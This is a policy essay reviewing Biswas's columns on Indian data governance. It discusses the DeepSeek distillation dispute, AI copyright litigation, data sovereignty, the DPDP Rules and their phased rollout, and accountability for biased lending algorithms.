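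In their model, a tax on the flow of data backfires in the same way as a tax per user, because users don't choose how much they upload. A charge on the data the company decides to keep seems closer to what Biswas wants and might work better, but it would still run into the problem of the HIV test.

### What DeepSeek did, and what OpenAI had done

The charge of waste is harder to apply to AI, because developers can train models on text that nobody had any other use for. Biswas turned to AI training in early 2025, in a Tribune article titled *DeepSeek’s rise spurs debate on data ethics*. He was less concerned with how much data companies take than with whose data it is.

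DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT and reportedly much cheaper to build, and stocks lost about $1 trillion in value within hours. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had breached OpenAI's terms of service by using its technology. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had "distilled" knowledge from OpenAI's models.

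Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many prompts and records its answers. The developer then gives the student the same prompts and adjusts the student's internal numbers after each batch to bring its answers closer to the teacher's. The developer does not need access to the teacher's training data or inner workings.

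Biswas cites the best-known paper on the technique, written in 2015 by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. Given a handwritten 2, a teacher might assign 90% to "2", 9% to "3" and 1% to "7". The 9% adds the information that this 2 looks a little like a 3. To give the smaller numbers more weight, the developer can raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With *T* = 2, they become about 70%, 22% and 7%. An outsider using a commercial chatbot usually gets only the text, and has to train the student on that.

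Biswas writes that the paper shows how distillation can make large language models more efficient. The paper came out before such models existed, and it tested distillation on image and speech recognition. But he is right that distillation is standard practice. He considers it "not precisely stealing".

He gives more room to the reply that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work without permission. Jason Koebler of 404 Media made the point in a headline: "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole from Us". Even if OpenAI was hypocritical, that wouldn't make DeepSeek innocent. The legal complaints also differ. OpenAI said DeepSeek had broken the contract that every customer accepts, while most of the writers whose work OpenAI used had no contract with it and rely on copyright. OpenAI would struggle to bring a copyright claim against DeepSeek, because American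 copyright law doesn't protect text that has no human author.

Biswas hopes that the dispute will lead to common global rules on how AI developers use data, including through distillation. He doesn't say what the rules should be. India has interests on both sides. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stressed the value of distillation and planned to host DeepSeek on Indian servers. At about the same time, the Federation of Indian Publishers, whose members include Bloomsbury, Penguin Random House and Rupa, asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using their books.

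### Courts have not converged on a common rule

The Delhi court first ruled on AI training in a different case, which the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in 2024. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused to stop OpenAI from using ANI's news while the case continues. According to Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train*, the judge found that the training was "fair dealing", an exception in India's Copyright Act, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT reproduced its articles from memory.

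Bansal also reasoned that nobody could afford to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources. An Indian government committee had already proposed a single compulsory licence, which Thyagarajan describes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. It would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for paying writers royalties set by law, so developers would not have to negotiate with every publisher.

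Both sides have appealed. ANI argues that fair dealing is a list of specific exceptions, narrower than American "fair use", and does not cover commercial copying on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI wants the judges to rule that Indian copyright law does not apply to training on servers abroad, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports. The court listed the appeals for 5 December 2026.

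In one case that Biswas mentions, Getty Images dropped its claim over training against Stability AI in London in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If other courts accept OpenAI's argument, a developer could train in the most permissive country and sell the model everywhere else. Biswas doesn't give this reason for the common rules he wants, but it is the best one.

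American law has moved the other way in one respect. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to develop a rival search tool. It was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning threatens chatbot makers too. Ross was building a direct substitute for Westlaw, so that is plausible for a chatbot that replaces a news site but less so for one trained on novels.

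The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which a court approved in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The judge had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled over the pirated copies, so the settlement does not establish that training needs a licence.

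The New York Times' case against OpenAI, which Biswas cites, is now one of more than a dozen that a New York judge is hearing together. Both sides have asked for a ruling without a trial. The US Justice Department has urged the judge to treat training as fair use. But in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, Albanese (2026) counted 52 outside briefs, of which 26 supported the writers and publishers and 18 supported OpenAI.

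Biswas returned to artists and AI on 27 March 2026 with a column in Business Standard titled "The sound of (AI) music: Innovation or a path to artist poverty?" Its summary describes a fear that AI will consume all existing art, turn out endless garbage and push artists into poverty. The emphasis is gloomier than in 2025, when he listed artists' lawsuits but ended by hoping for sensible rules. However, the headline is only a question and the fear may be other people's, so they don't establish that he has changed his mind.

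In the 2025 column, Biswas noted that Universal Music had urged Spotify and Apple Music not to let AI developers train on its songs. Universal has since agreed to license music for a platform with the AI company Udio, and Warner has deals with both Udio and its rival Suno, according to CyberPeace's *AI Didn't Just Learn to Make Music*. These deals are evidence against Bansal's view that licensing would make AI development unaffordable, at least in an industry where a few companies own most of the recordings.

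## What does he want from the law on privacy, surveillance and accountability?

Biswas wants Indian law to protect Indians' data from foreign governments and technology companies, and to change as quickly as the technology does. He argues for this protection in a 2024 Tribune column, *How data sovereignty is redefining digital governance*. The column opens with Edward Snowden's 2013 revelation that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from major internet firms through a programme called PRISM.

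The agency sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages linked to it. Biswas, like early news reports, inaccurately describes this as "tapping into the servers" of these firms. The legal basis is a part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that Congress renewed in April 2024. It requires American companies that receive an order to give the government foreigners' communications without a warrant. Biswas understates the problem when he writes that it "permits" them to do so.

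He concludes that data sovereignty is crucial for protecting privacy, supporting national and economic security and resisting global surveillance. The Indians he cites are less persuasive than his example of American surveillance. The industrialist Mukesh Ambani complained in 2019 of "data colonisation" by multinationals, and his son Akash called for self-reliance in AI. Their company, Reliance, owns the telecoms firm Jio and stands to gain from rules that hamper foreign competitors.

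### Where the data sits and whose law applies

Biswas's column conflates three ideas that an example can separate. He imagines a cloud company in one country with a call centre in another, whose staff need customers' details to help those customers. Suppose the company is American, the call centre is in the Philippines, and an Indian hospital pays the company to store its patients' records, which the company keeps on servers in Singapore.

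Data residency is where data is stored, in this case Singapore. Data sovereignty is about whose laws apply to the data. India can claim authority because the patients live there, Singapore because the servers are there, and the United States because the company is American. Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data inside a country. If India required this for hospital records, the company would have to move them to servers in India, and its staff in the Philippines might lose access.

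Biswas defines data residency as storing data in another country while it remains "unprocessed", but the term normally covers data stored anywhere, processed or not. He also writes that data is subject to the laws of both the country where it originated and the country where it is stored. That doesn't help a cloud company if one country orders it to disclose a record and the other forbids the disclosure.

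Moving the records to Mumbai would end Singapore's claim but not the American one. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Biswas stresses that the US government could reach anything physically located in the United States, which makes it sound as if location settles who can get the data. To avoid American orders, the hospital would need a provider without American ties, which a localisation rule alone wouldn't require.

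### Protection from the government at home

A more serious objection is that keeping data in India does nothing to protect Indians from their own government, which can arrest them, tax them and stop their benefits. Localisation may make things worse by putting more data within easy reach of Indian agencies. Biswas praises a 2023 book on data sovereignty that the legal scholar Anupam Chander co-edited. Chander and Uyên Lê made this same objection in *Data Nationalism* in 2015.

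Defenders of localisation can reply that Indians can vote against their own government and sue it, but have no vote in the United States and little chance of a remedy there. Indian police also have legitimate reasons to want evidence from foreign companies, and a request through American channels can take months. But the strength of this reply depends on the limits that India places on its own agencies.

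Those limits are loose. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act) is India's first general law on personal data. Biswas reports in *Legal framework to protect digital data must be flexible*, written for The Tribune in early 2025, that the Act gives the government broad exemptions on grounds such as public order, national security and friendly relations with other states. He neither contests these exemptions nor asks who would check their use. This is odd, because he treats American surveillance as the reason for data sovereignty, and secret access by an Indian agency is just as much a loss of privacy.

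The rules under the Act add to the worry. Rule 23 of the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by India's IT ministry (MeitY), lets the government require a company to hand over information for certain listed purposes. If disclosing the handover could harm India's sovereignty or security, the government can forbid the company to tell the person concerned. Rule 8 requires companies to keep personal data and activity logs for at least a year, for the same purposes. In the ministry's example, a customer buys an e-book and then deletes her account, and the shop must still keep her order details for the year. The rule therefore obliges companies to hoard data, a practice Biswas complained about in his data-tax column.

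India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may intrude on it only in proportion to a legitimate aim. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, contrasts that principle with the state's power to process data without consent. A court could still narrow the exemptions, but someone would first have to learn that an agency had used their data, and rule 23 can prevent them from finding out.

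### From the draft rules to the final ones

Biswas wrote his column on the DPDP Rules while the draft was still open for public comment. The ministry had published the draft on 3 January 2025, and the final version followed on 13 November. India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) counted 6,915 submissions in between.

He writes most about localisation. A 2019 bill would have made companies keep copies of sensitive data, such as health records, in India and would have banned the export of "critical" data. The government withdrew the bill in 2022. Under the 2023 Act, data could go anywhere except to countries the government named. Biswas credits this to "immaculate lobbying" by technology companies. He writes that the draft rules then "reinstated" localisation.

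The requirement to keep data in India applies only to "significant data fiduciaries". A data fiduciary is an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data. The government can designate one as significant because of the amount or sensitivity of its data or the risks it poses. Biswas expects Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to be on the list. These companies would have to keep in India only the kinds of data that the government specifies on the advice of a committee. The final rules kept this scheme and added that the committee must include officials from the IT ministry.

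Rule 15 addresses the PRISM problem more directly. It lets companies send data abroad but allows the Indian government to set conditions on making it available to a foreign state. The American cloud company could then face a US order to disclose the hospital's records and an Indian condition that forbids it. The rule at least concerns who sees the data, which matters more to the patients than where the servers are.

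Biswas reports that companies will need "verifiable" consent from a parent for children but can choose their own system for getting it. The final rules require the company to check that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult, using details it already holds, an identity document or a digital token. They don't clearly require it to check that this adult is the child's parent. In the ministry's examples, the child tells the company that she is a child, or a parent opens the account for her. The examples don't cover the harder case of a fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty.

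After a data breach in India, a company must tell each affected person "without delay" what happened, what the consequences may be and how to limit the harm. It must also inform the regulator at once and send a fuller account within 72 hours. The rule covers every breach, however small. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to notify individuals only when the risk to them is high. India's rule makes it harder for companies to play down a leak, but people who get many trivial warnings may ignore a serious one.

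Biswas mentions a fine of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for failing to take proper precautions against a breach. According to EY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025), the fine for failing to report a breach can be up to ₹200 crore, and a significant data fiduciary that neglects its extra duties can be fined up to ₹150 crore.

These ceilings are fixed, so they are a smaller share of a bigger company's turnover. If a company turns over ₹100,000 crore a year, ₹250 crore is 0.25% of that. The GDPR's ceiling for a security failure is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which for this company would be ₹2,000 crore. The Indian fines also go to the government, so people whose data leaked get none of the money.

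### Most of the law has not started

The rules take effect in three stages.

| Start date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the structure and procedures of the Data Protection Board, the regulator |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Privacy notices, security, breach reports, parental consent, deletion, audits, localisation, appeals and government demands for information |

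In December 2026, a company that suffers a breach has no duty under these rules to tell anyone. According to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), the Board's powers to investigate and fine data fiduciaries also start in May 2027.

Consent managers are companies that will let people give, track and withdraw consent across many websites and apps from one place. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, contrasts them with the consent tools on European websites, which work for the website's owner. An Indian consent manager will owe its duties to the individual. But people can't use one with companies until May 2027.

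Companies that want to become consent managers must apply to the Board, which had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had invited applications for the five posts in May. Chaudhary (2026) points out in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts have meanwhile been sending litigants to the Board.

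The government will choose the members, who have yet to be appointed. Three of the five people on the committee that recommends a chairperson are senior civil servants, and the government picks the other two. This may not matter much in a case against Meta, but it matters a great deal if someone complains about a ministry.

### A law that adapts easily

Biswas ends his column on the draft rules by asking for a law that can "easily and continuously adapt" to changes in technology, trade and geopolitics. A few lines earlier he writes that India urgently needs "a concrete law". These two requests can conflict, and he doesn't discuss how they fit together.

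Data localisation is an example of this conflict. A company deciding whether to build a data centre in India has to know which data it must keep there. Under the final rules, that depends on a committee's advice, and the government can change it later. The company might build a data centre it doesn't need, or put off the decision and miss the deadline. A law that specified which data must stay in India would avoid this but could be out of date within a few years.

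The ministry can amend the rules without asking Parliament for a new Act. This means it could respond quickly to a new kind of AI, but it could also widen its own access to data just as quickly. Biswas doesn't separate the parts of the law that should be easy to change, such as technical standards for encryption, from those that should be hard to change, such as a person's right to know who holds their data.

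Broad wording is a partial solution. The duty to take "reasonable security safeguards" can cover threats that nobody has thought of yet, so the ministry won't need to rewrite it often. But companies usually learn what counts as reasonable from a regulator's decisions, and the Board can't make any while it has no members.

So far India has had more flexibility than certainty. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government issued an order clarifying the requirements on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. Those requirements had not yet taken effect, more than three years after Parliament passed the Act, so Biswas's request for a concrete law is more urgent than his request for a flexible one.

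### Who answers for an algorithm's decision?

A self-employed contractor in Punjab received a lower credit limit than people with identical finances. The business advisory firm IMA India cites the case from NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade body, and attributes the lower limit to variables that nobody had audited for fairness. Lending algorithms may use postcodes or how often people top up their phones, which can stand in for income and community. The contractor might blame the lender, the developer of the algorithm or whoever supplied the data.

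Biswas gives the contractor little help. He credits the GDPR with promoting "algorithmic transparency", wants developers to vet training data, and describes what companies must do after a breach, but the contractor's data may never have leaked. He sets out no scheme of liability, audit or appeal for algorithmic decisions in his columns on official statistics, hallucinations, data sovereignty, the draft rules and DeepSeek.

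He returned to AI policy in *AI sovereignty*, written for The Tribune ahead of India's AI summit of February 2026, but that article is about countries' control over their own AI technologies. National control wouldn't settle the contractor's complaint, since the Indian model Sarvam 105B gave the most uneven salary advice in the RupeeBias test.

In the EU, the contractor could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

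In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave for lenders who have a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends.

A right of appeal has a statistical weakness, though. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. A rejected applicant can't detect this ten-point gap from a single refusal. Even with 100 applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 from each group, the standard error is 0.7 points and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Only someone with the lender's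 records can do that calculation, so individual appeals need to be backed by audits. One might have expected Biswas to make this argument, given how much he writes about sampling.

Such an audit also requires the lender to know, or estimate, which group each applicant belongs to. A company that collects as little personal data as possible may be unable to show that it treats castes equally. Biswas wants less data collection and less discrimination, but here the two goals conflict.

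### India's duty to check algorithms

Rule 13 of the DPDP Rules requires a significant data fiduciary, every 12 months, to assess the effects of its data processing, arrange an audit and have the main findings sent to the Board. The fiduciary must also take care to verify that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This duty is wider than in the draft, which covered only algorithmic software according to *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas.

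The rule may still miss the contractor's case. It covers software for hosting, displaying, storing or sharing personal data, and for similar activities, but it doesn't mention scoring people or making decisions about them. The Act gives people rights such as seeing, correcting and erasing their data and having complaints heard, but no right to contest an automated decision or to be treated equally by an algorithm. A regulator could read "rights" to include constitutional ones, but nobody will know whether it will until the Board decides a case. The duty also doesn't apply to a small lender that the government hasn't designated as significant.

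The Act does require any data fiduciary to make sure that personal data likely to be used for a decision about someone are complete, accurate and consistent. This matches Biswas's view that bad data cause bad AI, and it has the same limit, because the contractor's postcode and phone top-ups may all be correct and still lead to a biased decision.

There is even less regulation outside finance. No Indian rule requires employers to check how biased their AI hiring tools are. According to IMA India, the AI guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025 are voluntary and carry no penalties. IMA India also describes an experiment at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore in which ChatGPT repeatedly shortlisted job candidates with identical qualifications, drawn equally from Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and the general category. Dominant castes made up 84% of those it chose,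 compared with about a third if the choice had been random. This result conflicts with the tests of Indian surnames on résumés that found no significant caste effect, so it doesn't settle how biased such tools are.

### What lenders check

The best evidence on what Indian institutions do comes from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Between February and May 2025, it surveyed 612 banks and other financial institutions that hold close to 90% of the sector's assets. The RBI's *FREE AI Committee Report* (2025) states that 127 of them, about 21%, were using or developing AI. The percentages below are shares of those 127.

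| Practice | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% | 44 |
| Had people involved in the system's decisions | 28% | 36 |
| Monitored for changes in the data or the model | 21% | 27 |
| Kept audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Used tools to interpret the model's output | 15% | 19 |
| Carried out regular audits | 14% | 18 |
| Had procedures for reducing bias | 10% | 13 |

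Testing only during development leaves a serious gap. A lender might test a model on salaried customers in cities, find no bias, and then use it on farmers who earn income twice a year. The original test wouldn't show whether the model treats the farmers fairly.

The figures need some care, partly because the 127 include institutions that were still developing their first system and had nothing in use to audit. Only about 80 of the 583 AI applications in the survey were for credit decisions, and many of the others were for customer service, marketing or cybersecurity, where a missing bias test is often less harmful. The survey also counts a large bank and a small lender equally. Since mainly large banks had board-level oversight of AI, the share of *loans* that went through a bias test could be well above 35%. But the survey doesn't measure that share, and "tested for bias" could mean anything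 from a full comparison of approval rates to a brief check of a spreadsheet.

The Reserve Bank's committee is clearer than Biswas about responsibility. It says an institution that deploys AI is fully accountable for the results, however automated the system is, and cannot shift the blame to the model. It also says customers should ideally be able to challenge AI decisions and ask for clarification. The committee's report only makes recommendations, although IMA India calls the framework binding.

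If lenders followed them, the Punjab contractor would complain to his lender, regardless of who built the algorithm. The lender would then need a record of the data it used and the version of the model that set his limit. Only about 23 of the 127 institutions kept audit logs.
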